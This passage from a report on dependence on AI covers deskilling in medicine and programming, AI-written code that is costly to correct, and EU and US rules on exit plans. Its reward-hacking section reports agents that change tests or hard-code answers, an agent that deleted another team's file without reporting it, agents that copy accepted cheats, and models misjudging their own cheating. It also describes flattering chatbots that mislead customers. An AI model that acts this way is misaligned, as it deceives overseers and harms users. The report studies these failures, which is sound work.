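That support is weaker than it sounds, because countries' scores differ from one another far more than they change over time, so a model can fit the whole collection well without explaining the changes. Having the internet at home is also very different from having a machine do your mathematics. ChatGPT was not released until the end of November 2022, so these pupils could not have used it to do their homework. The internet could still have lowered their scores, for instance by distracting them, but we would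 learn little from that about delegation.

The average score in richer countries fell by 28 points over the period, including 17 points between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Each test also involved a new group of 15-year-olds, so a lower score probably means that they had learned less than an earlier group, rather than that anyone had forgotten anything. Park and colleagues accept that the data cannot establish a cause, but the recovery time depends directly on the number they drew from the data.

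The estimate for pilots has a similar weakness. Park and colleagues report that 38 percent of pilots failed basic awareness tasks, treat this as a 38 percent loss of capability and spread it over a 20-year career. But that failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the average pilot lost 38 percent of their capability. They cite Casner and Schooler's *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) for the figure, but in that study, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, 18 pilots flew a simulated arrival at New York's Kennedy airport while the researchers asked them from time to time what they were thinking about. That kind of experiment can't show how quickly pilots lose a skill over 20 years.

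### What retraining can repair

How long it takes to go back depends on what people have lost. A doctor who has become inattentive still has the skill, and may need only a few weeks without the software if Pedersen and colleagues are right about the Polish result. A pilot who learned to navigate without a map display but has grown rusty also has a skill to build on, and can take a refresher course.

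People who never learned the skill need full training. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two Israeli specialists who wrote to the journal about the Polish study, worry that trainees who look for the software's marks may never learn to search the way the best doctors do. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pooled five trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI. Its priority for future research is how well trainees perform without AI after training with it. The Norwegian trial can't show this, because even its less experienced doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began.

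Teaching colonoscopy without the software requires doctors who can do it themselves. Every doctor in the Polish study had learned the job long before the software arrived, and, as with the closed medical schools, it would take decades for the last of them to retire. That leaves time to notice that younger colleagues can't manage without it. The danger is that nobody will check, because trainees get good results with the software.

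If the last teachers retired, relearning from textbooks would be slow, and in medicine patients would suffer from the mistakes. AI could show trainees the growths they had missed, but that would be little use if people were giving up the AI because its judgment had turned out to be wrong.

Relearning also requires a way to tell good work from bad. A trainee in colonoscopy can get laboratory results within days. Somebody relearning how to advise a client or judge an argument may not find out for years, if ever, whether they were right. These are also the kinds of work in which approval training is most likely to reward an answer for sounding good. So although more seems to be at stake in a hospital, skill in judgment could be harder to rebuild than skill in spotting growths.

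So far, clinics that use AI in colonoscopy can mostly go back to working without it. Doctors still do the rest of the procedure themselves, the equipment works with the software off, and the Norwegian clinics carried on normally after removing it. A hospital that let AI plan its treatments would find it harder to go back, and the same may become true of firms whose programmers no longer write code themselves.

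### Reserving a fifth of the work for people

Park and colleagues propose that people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI, or about one day a week. They report that this preserves 92 percent more capability when $K$ is 0.9. The percentage is large because average capability in the simulation starts so low. It rises from 0.159 to 0.305, so people would still have lost about 70 percent of their capability. Capability passes one half, the level they treat as resilient, only when people do 40 percent of their work unaided. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who spends one day a week without AI ends up with only a fifth of their potential skill.

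The Polish doctors worked without the software even more often, in 47 percent of the later colonoscopies, and their detection rate in those still fell. If AI caused the fall, either 20 percent is far too little or lack of practice wasn't the problem. Japanese doctors with a similar mix of aided and unaided colonoscopies kept their skills. The colonoscopy evidence therefore doesn't support 20 percent in particular.

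Practicing without the software on real patients can also mean missing more adenomas. In the American hospitals, the software raised detection by about 4 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that did 200 of its 1,000 colonoscopies a year without it would miss an adenoma in roughly eight more people. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, some of which could take place in simulation. They also want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI. This would cost little, and a hospital that saw its doctors' unaided performance falling could increase their practice before the decline became serious.

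What people practise matters at least as much as how much they practise. Casner and colleagues found that pilots had kept most of their skill at flying by hand but were weaker at the thinking that flying requires. American aviation regulators have recommended more flying by hand, but an hour of navigating without the map display would probably do pilots more good. The equivalent for office workers who use chatbots might be to work out a conclusion before asking the AI for one.

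A health service could also have one doctor in five always work without AI while the rest always use it. In Park and colleagues' model, the first group would keep full capability and the others would fall to about 0.16, for an average of 0.33. That is hardly better than the 0.305 from giving every doctor one day a week without AI, but the service would still have doctors who could do the work well and teach it. There would be too few of them to treat every patient if the software suddenly failed. A service should therefore concentrate the practice in this way if it worries more about running out of teachers than about a sudden failure, and otherwise spread it widely.

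## Software that AI systems write and maintain

A company that stops using an AI programming agent still has every program the agent wrote, and other software may depend on those programs. The code runs without the model that produced it, so switching vendors changes only who writes new programs. The existing code is a separate switching cost, which grows as the agent writes more. A hospital that stops using detection software doesn't have this problem, because it keeps nothing the software made.

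### How a shortcut becomes expensive to remove

Developers reward programming agents mainly for code that passes its tests or satisfies a reviewer, which is only a proxy for code that works properly. Tests cover a limited number of cases, so an agent can pass all of them with code that is wrong in others, and these errors can build up. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026), a synthesis of other people's research with no new data, points out that a change can also pass the tests for one part of a system and break something elsewhere, such as compatibility with older versions.

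Suppose a company asks an agent for a function that splits a bill equally between friends, with two tests. A £9 bill between three people should come to £3 each, and a £10 bill between four should come to £2.50 each. The agent writes a function that divides the total and drops any fraction of a penny, and both tests pass. But when three people split a £100 bill, the function charges them £33.33 each, which adds up to only £99.99.

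Some months later the company's accounts don't balance. A second agent, told to make them balance, calculates the remainder of each division and enters it as "rounding". It also writes a test that requires a rounding entry of 1p whenever three people split £100. A third agent builds a refund program that also drops the remainder, so that refunds match payments.

Then somebody notices the missing pennies and corrects the first function, so that one of the three friends pays £33.34. The payments now add up to £100, but the accounting program still adds a penny for rounding, so the books show £100.01. Tests that used to pass now fail, and the easiest way for an agent to make them pass, if told to, is to undo the correction. To fix the fault properly, the company has to change all three programs together and keep the old rule for refunds on old bills.

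Suppose a company uses a function that splits bills and loses an average of a penny on each. Correcting it on the first day would have taken a few minutes. Three years later, 60 programs depend on the function, and checking them costs £500 each, or £30,000 in total. If the company splits 500,000 bills a year, the fault costs it £5,000 a year. A manager who looks five years ahead sees that fixing the fault would save only £25,000, less than the cost of the checks, and leaves it alone. The lost pennies matter little, but other code can also come to depend on code with a security hole.

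A programmer who understood all three programs could have seen what was going on. Rohde worries that companies will have fewer such people, because managers see working code and conclude that they no longer need the staff who used to understand it. Rohde calls the result "capability debt", after "technical debt", the programmers' term for quick fixes that somebody must clean up later.

### How much of the code AI writes

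Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic added to its products and internal systems. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the company's stock-market filing, puts the share for September at over 90 percent. At Google, AI generated 75 percent of new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and engineers still have to approve it. The share was probably lower at other firms. In a survey of 1,149 technology professionals, described in EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), respondents estimated that AI had written or significantly helped with an average of 42 percent of their code in 2025.

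These percentages are hard to compare because companies may count different things. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explains that the answer depends, for example, on whether a company includes short scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Those scripts can't entrench the AI that wrote them, because nobody keeps them.

The volume of new code matters more for entrenchment than the percentage written by AI. From July to September 2026, the average Anthropic engineer added more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would now need more than 22 hours a day to read the same proportion. People can therefore check only a small part of the new code closely, and AI has to review most of the rest.

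More code doesn't necessarily mean more work gets done. Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in code per engineer. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered that figure and estimated that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output, though some colleagues disagreed. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If agents write three lines where a person would have written one, the company has gained much less and has three times as much code to maintain.

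There is some evidence that quality suffers. In a 2025 study, Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared about 800 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The projects with Cursor produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Warnings from automatic checks for likely faults rose by roughly 30 percent and stayed up, and the code became about 40 percent more complex. The researchers found that both increases later slowed the projects down. This is close to the mechanism in the example. However, Cursor's models in that study were much weaker than those of late 2026, and a warning is only a sign of a possible defect.

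### How often agents cheat

An agent can also pass its tests by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It might change the test, or write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often reward hacking happens in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

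The tracker's test for cheating covers 20 models. The table combines figures from the tracker's pages with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
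| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best, and the rates for Google's three models differ greatly. A customer can therefore avoid most of this cheating by choosing a different model, which was not true of flattery. But even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that completes 10,000 tasks cheats in 80 of them. Ordinary work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but large companies give their agents far more than 10,000 tasks.

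A better model would still inherit the old code and might learn to cheat from it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that anything passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated. The rate was 94 percent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

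Rejecting a cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Seventy percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem with a clean record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

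Agents copied these cheats from others, so a cheat can outlast the agent that invented it. A record of recent attempts at a task differs from a company's ten-year-old code, and the agents may have taken an accepted cheat as permission to cheat. Still, the experiments suggest that a company should delete rejected work from whatever its agents can read, because labeling it with a warning does little.

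Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about agents that users posted online. An AI model sorted them, and nobody verified them. About 41 percent describe no real damage, and 38 percent describe a loss that the user could recover. In 17 percent, recovery had a real cost, and in 3.4 percent the harm was critical or irreversible. Only 45 reports concern tampering with tests. This count is weak evidence of how common tampering is, because users can't complain about a hidden defect until they find it.

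### Programmers who would rather not work without AI

METR (2026) learned how attached programmers have become to AI coding tools while trying to repeat an experiment. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, who had a median of ten years' experience and submitted more than 800 tasks.

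In METR's later study, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI, and others declined to take part in the study.

In METR's follow-up study, developers who returned from the first study took 18 percent less time with AI than without it, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but either result could be due to chance. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because developers withheld the tasks on which AI would have helped most.

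These developers could still program without AI. METR thinks they avoided it mainly because they expected AI to save them so much time. METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, and some might have been more willing to work without AI at the old rate. Their reluctance is a switching cost, but an employer could overcome it with higher pay and longer deadlines, whereas restoring lost skill takes training. If nobody will do the work without AI, researchers also have no comparison for judging whether AI is making the software worse.

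Skill is a greater concern for people who are still learning, as it was for trainee doctors. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percent of the marks (the paper gives the gap as 17 percent). They were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors). The researchers suggest that people without AI made more mistakes during the tasks and learned from fixing them. A programmer would also need debugging skills to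 trace a missing penny through three programs.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write everything, finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Seven asked it only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent. Four who repeatedly asked it to find their errors did worst, taking 31 minutes and scoring 24 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and the gains were concentrated among those who had asked for explanations.

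Participants took the quiz right after a lesson of at most 35 minutes, so the experiment can't show what happens over a career. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to harm learning more than the chat assistant they tested, because users don't even have to think of a question. Their early trials also had trouble similar to METR's. In the first, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite stricter warnings.

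### When AI makes correction cheaper

All of this assumes that removing old code stays expensive. AI may be lowering that cost faster than it adds to the problem. An AI agent can read code in a language that few people still know, explain what it does, write the missing tests and rewrite all of it for a newer system. Several companies have published figures for this work, which programmers call migration.

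Airbnb reported in March 2025 that it had converted almost 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another in six weeks. It had expected the job to take a year and a half of engineering time by hand. An automated process converted 75 percent of the files in under four hours, and 97 percent after four days of improvements to the process. Engineers dealt with the rest themselves.

Google reported that three of its developers completed 39 migrations in a year. AI wrote about three-quarters of the code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half the usual time.

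Amazon made the largest claim. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in August 2024 that an AI tool had cut the average time to upgrade an application to a newer version of the Java language from 50 working days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 years of developers' work and $260 million a year. Amazon sells that tool, so it had a reason to estimate generously. But all three companies were using models far weaker than the current ones, and the costs have probably fallen since.

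Savings on this scale would change the decision about the missing pennies. If an agent can check each of the 60 dependent programs for £50 instead of £500, the correction costs £3,000, which is less than the fault costs in a year, so the company should make it at once. For software, the switching cost may fall over time even as the amount of code grows, and a fault that was too expensive to fix in 2024 may be worth fixing in 2027.

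An AI agent that can read and explain Horizon's outdated code would make the Post Office less dependent on Fujitsu's knowledge of the system. It would not help introduce new software to staff in 11,500 branches.

Faults survive migration, however, because engineers usually check a migration by confirming that the new program gives the same results as the old one. That check is also why AI does migration so well, since the old program supplies an answer to every test. If an agent translated the bill-splitting function into another language, three friends would still pay £33.33 each, and the tests would pass. The figures from Airbnb, Google and Amazon are therefore good evidence that AI makes it cheaper to leave an old language, tool or supplier, but much weaker evidence about correcting a fault, because somebody first has to know that £99.99 is the wrong total.

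### Whether the repairing model shares the fault

If people can no longer read most of the code, they will also need AI to find such faults. This is an instance of Shulman's general argument that people would use AI to undo the harm AI had done. The argument is strongest when the model that looks for faults doesn't share the weaknesses of the model that made them.

Asking a model to judge its own work is not enough. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute asked five leading models whether they had cheated in its tests, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. A company could instead have a model that rarely cheats review the work of one that often does. The wide spread in Gray Swan's results makes this a sensible precaution.

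A second model may still miss the same things. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program independently and ran every version on a million test cases. Most of the versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. AI models are trained on much of the same text and in similar ways, so they presumably share at least as many blind spots.

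Tests help more when the agent can't see or change them. In the bill-splitting example, a hidden test that split £100 between three people would have caught the fault on the first day. The person who writes such tests has to work from what the program should do. An agent that writes tests from what the existing code does will record the code's faults as correct behaviour, as the accounting agent did with its penny for rounding.

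A machine-checked proof goes further because it covers every possible case. Someone first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. For the bill, it might be that the shares add up to the total, whatever the total and however many people share it. An agent must then prove that its code meets the specification, and a small separate program checks each step of the proof by fixed rules. Nobody trained the checker on approval, so it cannot share the agent's faults, and a persuasive explanation cannot affect its result. The function that drops the remainder would fail because there is no valid proof that it meets the specification.

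Programs with proofs have done well in testing. Around 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate code into instructions for the machine, and found more than 325 errors. One of the compilers, CompCert, had a machine-checked proof for most of its parts. They found a few errors in the parts without a proof but none in the parts with one, even after about six years of computer time.

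Such proofs used to take so much work that people wrote them only for small and critical programs. The first proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write long proofs, so companies could use them for much more of their software, including code that an earlier model wrote.

But a proof shows only that the code meets its specification. A function that charges one friend the whole £100 and the others nothing also produces shares that add up to the total. To rule this out, the specification needs a second condition, that no two shares differ by more than a penny. If an agent wrote both the specification and the code, it could omit that condition and the proof would still succeed. People therefore have to read the specification, which is usually much easier than reading the program because it is shorter and doesn't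 describe how the program works.

This removes the circularity for software whose purpose people can define exactly, such as splitting bills, keeping accounts or encrypting messages. For programs that answer medical questions or decide on loans, companies still have to rely partly on whether a reviewer likes the result, because nobody has an exact definition of a good answer or a fair decision.

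## Laws that require a way out

A company that makes loan decisions with a model it can't fully check can at least prepare to stop using it. But preparation costs money every year and helps only if something goes wrong, so many companies will do too little. The European Union now requires some of this preparation, and the US government has told its own agencies to avoid getting stuck with one AI supplier.

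Suppose a bank in the EU receives 20,000 enquiries a day, and a chatbot built on a commercial language model answers 16,000 of them. Customers rate the chatbot highly, but after a year the bank discovers that it tends to confirm whatever they hope is true. When they say they assume they can close a fixed-term account early without a penalty, it often agrees, although the bank charges three months' interest.

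Consumer law already forbids the bank from misleading its customers, whether it uses a person or a machine. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had given wrong advice about a discount. The bank therefore has to fix the problem, and several newer laws affect how easily it could.

| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies |
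|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU | Since 17 January 2025 |
| Data Act, rules on switching | Cloud providers with customers in the EU | Since 12 September 2025, with a ban on switching charges from 12 January 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Suppliers and users of those systems in the EU | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
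| Memorandum M-25-22 | US federal agencies | Purchases that agencies put out to bid from about October 2025 |

### Exit plans at banks

DORA covers the computer services that financial firms buy from outside suppliers. Its exit rules apply to services that support a "critical or important function", which broadly means one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. The bank's chatbot probably qualifies if customers depend on it to block stolen cards, but a chatbot that only gave opening hours would not.

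The act, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a firm to have a written exit plan for any qualifying service and to have "sufficiently tested" it. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. It has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it back in-house. Its contract must also require the old supplier to keep the service running during the move.

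The plan required by DORA must cover a decline in the quality of the service as well as the supplier's collapse, so misleading answers fall within its scope. DORA doesn't specify how often a firm must test the plan. Supplementary EU rules require plans to be realistic and based on plausible scenarios.

Before signing a contract, the bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, but it may still choose a single supplier. The alternative it names can be another AI company that trains its models in much the same way.

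### Leaving a cloud provider

The Data Act requires providers of cloud services to let customers move to a competing service or to their own computers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) expects most providers of online software, platforms and computing infrastructure to have to comply. That would probably include a company that hosts a language model for a bank.

Under the act, the supplier can demand at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can justify a claim that 30 days is technically unfeasible. If the bank gives notice on 1 February 2027, the supplier must complete the switch by about the start of May, or by the start of November if the longer period applies. The service continues in the meantime, and the bank can extend the period if the bank isn't ready.

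Until 12 January 2027, suppliers may charge for switching only what it directly costs them, and after that they may charge nothing. Deloitte Legal points out that they can still impose proportionate penalties for ending a contract early. The ban also doesn't reduce the customer's own costs. Suppose the supplier would have charged €50,000 to transfer the bank's records, and the bank must spend €2 million rewriting prompts, testing the new model and training staff. Abolishing the charge reduces the bank's total cost by 2.4 percent.

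The bank can take its own data with it in a form that other software can read. The supplier doesn't have to hand over trade secrets or intellectual property, so the bank would get records of its customers' conversations but probably not a copy of the model, even if the supplier had adjusted the model for the bank. Only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, have to help the customer get equivalent results from the new service. The ban on switching charges doesn't apply if the supplier built most of a service's main features for one customer and doesn't sell the service widely.

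The act is meant to help customers switch to another vendor's service "covering the same service type". A bank could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, but that model may flatter customers too.

### Stopping a high-risk system

The AI Act comes closest to requiring that people be able to switch AI off, but only for systems it classes as high-risk because they are used for purposes such as hiring or assessing borrowers. Under *Article 14*, which the European Commission publishes online, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias.

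An organisation that uses such a system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to tell the supplier and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the supplier doesn't, national authorities can order it to, according to SpringLex, a website that reproduces the law.

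These articles don't require anyone to be able to do the work once the system has stopped, so staff at a hospital or bank that complies fully could still be afraid to press the stop button.

The bank's chatbot probably isn't high-risk in any case, because it answers questions about penalties rather than evaluating creditworthiness. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if it evaluates a person's creditworthiness for an essential service such as a mortgage. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also count call-centre systems as high-risk if they infer from customers' voices whether they are happy or angry. A telephone version of the chatbot that listened for anger would therefore be high-risk, even if its answers were no more misleading. Otherwise, the bank's main duty under the act is to make clear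 to customers that they are dealing with AI. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, dates this duty from August 2026.

If the bank also used the chatbot to assess loan applicants, it could take on the legal duties of the chatbot's provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that this happens when a firm puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. The bank would then have to correct a model it couldn't retrain. The original supplier would have to help, for instance by disclosing known limitations, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Without that help, the bank might be able to comply only by withdrawing the system.

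The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU did this because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Systems on the market before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

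This exemption could discourage the corrections the act is meant to bring about. Suppose an exempt system wrongly rejects some borrowers, and redesigning it would cost the supplier €500,000. If the redesign counts as a significant change, the supplier must also bring the whole system into line with the act, which might cost another €1.5 million. The correction would then cost €2 million in total, while leaving the fault alone would cost nothing extra. Many fixes will be too small to end the exemption, but a fault that comes from a model's training may need a large one.

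Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also ask the developer of a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, to reduce a serious risk to the EU as a whole, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission could send the same request to every large developer at once, which is the closest EU law comes to a class-wide correction of AI models.

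Bad advice about savings accounts would hardly justify a recall, but a fault that distorted the judgment of hundreds of millions of people might. If the bank had built the chatbot on another company's model, it could use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report that company for breaking the rules on such models, but training a model on people's approval doesn't break those rules.

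### Guidance for American agencies

The US government's main guidance on AI lock-in is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to the heads of federal agencies. It applies primarily to government, according to AGORA's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)*, so an American bank would have no duties under it.

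GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* quotes the White House memorandum's instruction to "pay careful attention to vendor sourcing, data portability and long-term interoperability". The aim is to let an agency take its data to another supplier and connect the new system to its existing software. The memorandum exempts national security systems, so it would not have covered the classified networks where the Pentagon relied on Claude.

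An executive order of July 2025 went further on one point. It told agencies to require truthful answers from the language models they buy, and to make the supplier pay for decommissioning a model if the agency ends the contract because the supplier broke those terms. The order mainly targeted ideological bias, but a model that misled people to please them could also fail its truthfulness requirement. The order applies to every supplier and moves part of the switching cost to the company at fault, though the agency would still have to find a replacement.

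### If every available model shared the fault

Suppose the bank tests every model it could buy and finds that they all mislead customers in the same way. This is realistic, since all 102 models in the comparison described earlier showed some flattery. Even if the bank carried out its DORA exit plan perfectly and left its supplier within three months without paying a switching charge, it would go on giving customers wrong answers and breaking consumer law.

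The bank could close the chatbot and use people. If one employee can deal with 50 enquiries a day, the bank already has 80 employees for the 4,000 enquiries that the chatbot doesn't answer, and it would need another 320 for the rest. Hiring and training them would take months, and if 100 similar banks discovered the fault together, they would all be looking for a total of 32,000 staff at once. An exit plan written for one supplier's failure would probably assume that the bank could hire or borrow staff from elsewhere.

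The bank could also go back to an older kind of software that shows customers fixed answers approved by the bank's lawyers. If those answers dealt with half of the chatbot's enquiries, the bank would need only 160 more employees. It might keep the language model to choose among the answers, as long as the model couldn't write its own. For a while, the service would be slower and less pleasant and the bank's position would be expensive and embarrassing, but the bank would have stopped misleading people.

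A bank that let the model decide which customers were creditworthy would find it harder to replace, because a fixed list of answers can't assess creditworthiness. The bank would need loan officers or an older scoring method whose weaknesses it understood.

### Whether exit plans work in practice

RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports that Copla, a compliance company, believes most financial institutions think a right to terminate the contract satisfies the law, and discover that it doesn't when someone tests the exit on an important function. This is plausible, but Copla has a commercial interest, so its opinion is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

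The British bank TSB offers better evidence of how hard an exit can be. In April 2018 it moved its customers from computer systems it rented from Lloyds, its former owner, to a new platform. Despite more than two years of preparation, large numbers of customers could not use their accounts, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The move and its aftermath cost the bank about £330 million that year, and regulators later fined it £48.65 million. A law firm investigating for TSB's board found that testers had tried the platform under heavy load in only one of its two data centres.

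TSB had a detailed plan and had tested part of it. Its failure suggests that a law requiring "sufficiently tested" plans depends heavily on who decides what is sufficient. TSB's failure predates DORA, though, and a bank's central accounts are much harder to move than a chatbot. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months without any reported failure on this scale.

Outages are a narrower test, because they show whether a firm can wait for a repair but little about whether it could leave a supplier for good. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted companies around the world, including Lloyds and Halifax, for much of a day. An incident like this can reveal that a bank depends on a supplier it had barely thought about, but nobody changes supplier in a day. To find out whether it could leave for good, a bank would have to switch its chatbot off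 for a week and see how its staff coped.

### What it costs to stay able to leave

If the bank employed 320 people at €45,000 each as a reserve in case the chatbot failed, it would spend €14.4 million a year. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that it will need them, and that being without them would cost the bank €100 million. The reserve is then worth €5 million a year to the bank, far less than it costs. But if customers would lose another €250 million, the reserve is worth €17.5 million a year to the bank and its customers together, which is more than it costs. A bank that counted only its own losses would still refuse to pay for it.

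A cheaper precaution would be to send one in every 20 enquiries, chosen at random, to a person. That is 1,000 enquiries a day, which would take 20 employees and cost €900,000 a year. These employees could not replace the chatbot by themselves, but they could train the people who would. Like the practice that researchers recommend for doctors, this would also let the bank compare results with and without AI. The bank might then have noticed within weeks that the chatbot, unlike the employees, was promising penalty-free withdrawals.

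To keep a second AI supplier ready, the bank has to test its prompts on two models, pay for two security reviews and repeat the work whenever either company releases a new version. It also shares customers' data with one more company, which gives thieves another place to steal it from.

Slower adoption can harm customers too. A good chatbot answers at night and in languages that the bank's staff don't speak, and customers who need that service go without it while the bank prepares exit plans. Legal duties also burden small suppliers more than large ones, which can spread the cost over more customers. Rules meant to make switching easier could therefore reduce the number of suppliers. DORA partly allows for the burden on smaller buyers by scaling its duties to a firm's size and risk.

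### Whether competition would be enough

These costs lead some people to prefer competition. The OECD's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026) lists a competitive American AI market as the first theme of Vought's memorandum, and the Pentagon also concluded that it needed several suppliers. If buyers can leave easily, a company whose model misleads people will lose contracts. Even when every model shares a fault, the first company to fix it can take customers from the others.

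This argument is stronger for banks than for the public, because a bank is responsible for what its chatbot tells people and can afford to test models before buying one. If enough banks asked for models that correct customers' mistakes, developers would have a reason to train them.

Having several suppliers protects a buyer only when they don't all fail in the same way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A firm that had spread its work across different cloud providers could still have had all of it stop if its computers at every provider ran CrowdStrike's software. CrowdStrike's customers at least had a correct version to go back to, but if every developer trains models in the same faulty way, there is no good version until somebody develops one.

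How much competition helps also depends on what buyers measure. The bank in the example watched its chatbot's customer ratings for a year, and they were excellent. Competition can't do much good until buyers check whether the answers are true, and some will check only if a regulator makes them.

People or simpler software, rather than competition, would have to keep the work going while developers look for a fix. Governments could give every developer the same deadline, as the ozone treaty did for makers of CFCs, but a deadline would help the bank only if it could serve its customers until a better model arrived. Financial supervisors may be able to make banks prepare for that wait without a new law. DORA already requires banks to have tested plans for leaving a supplier, so supervisors could ask them to include a test in which no comparable AI model is available from anyone.
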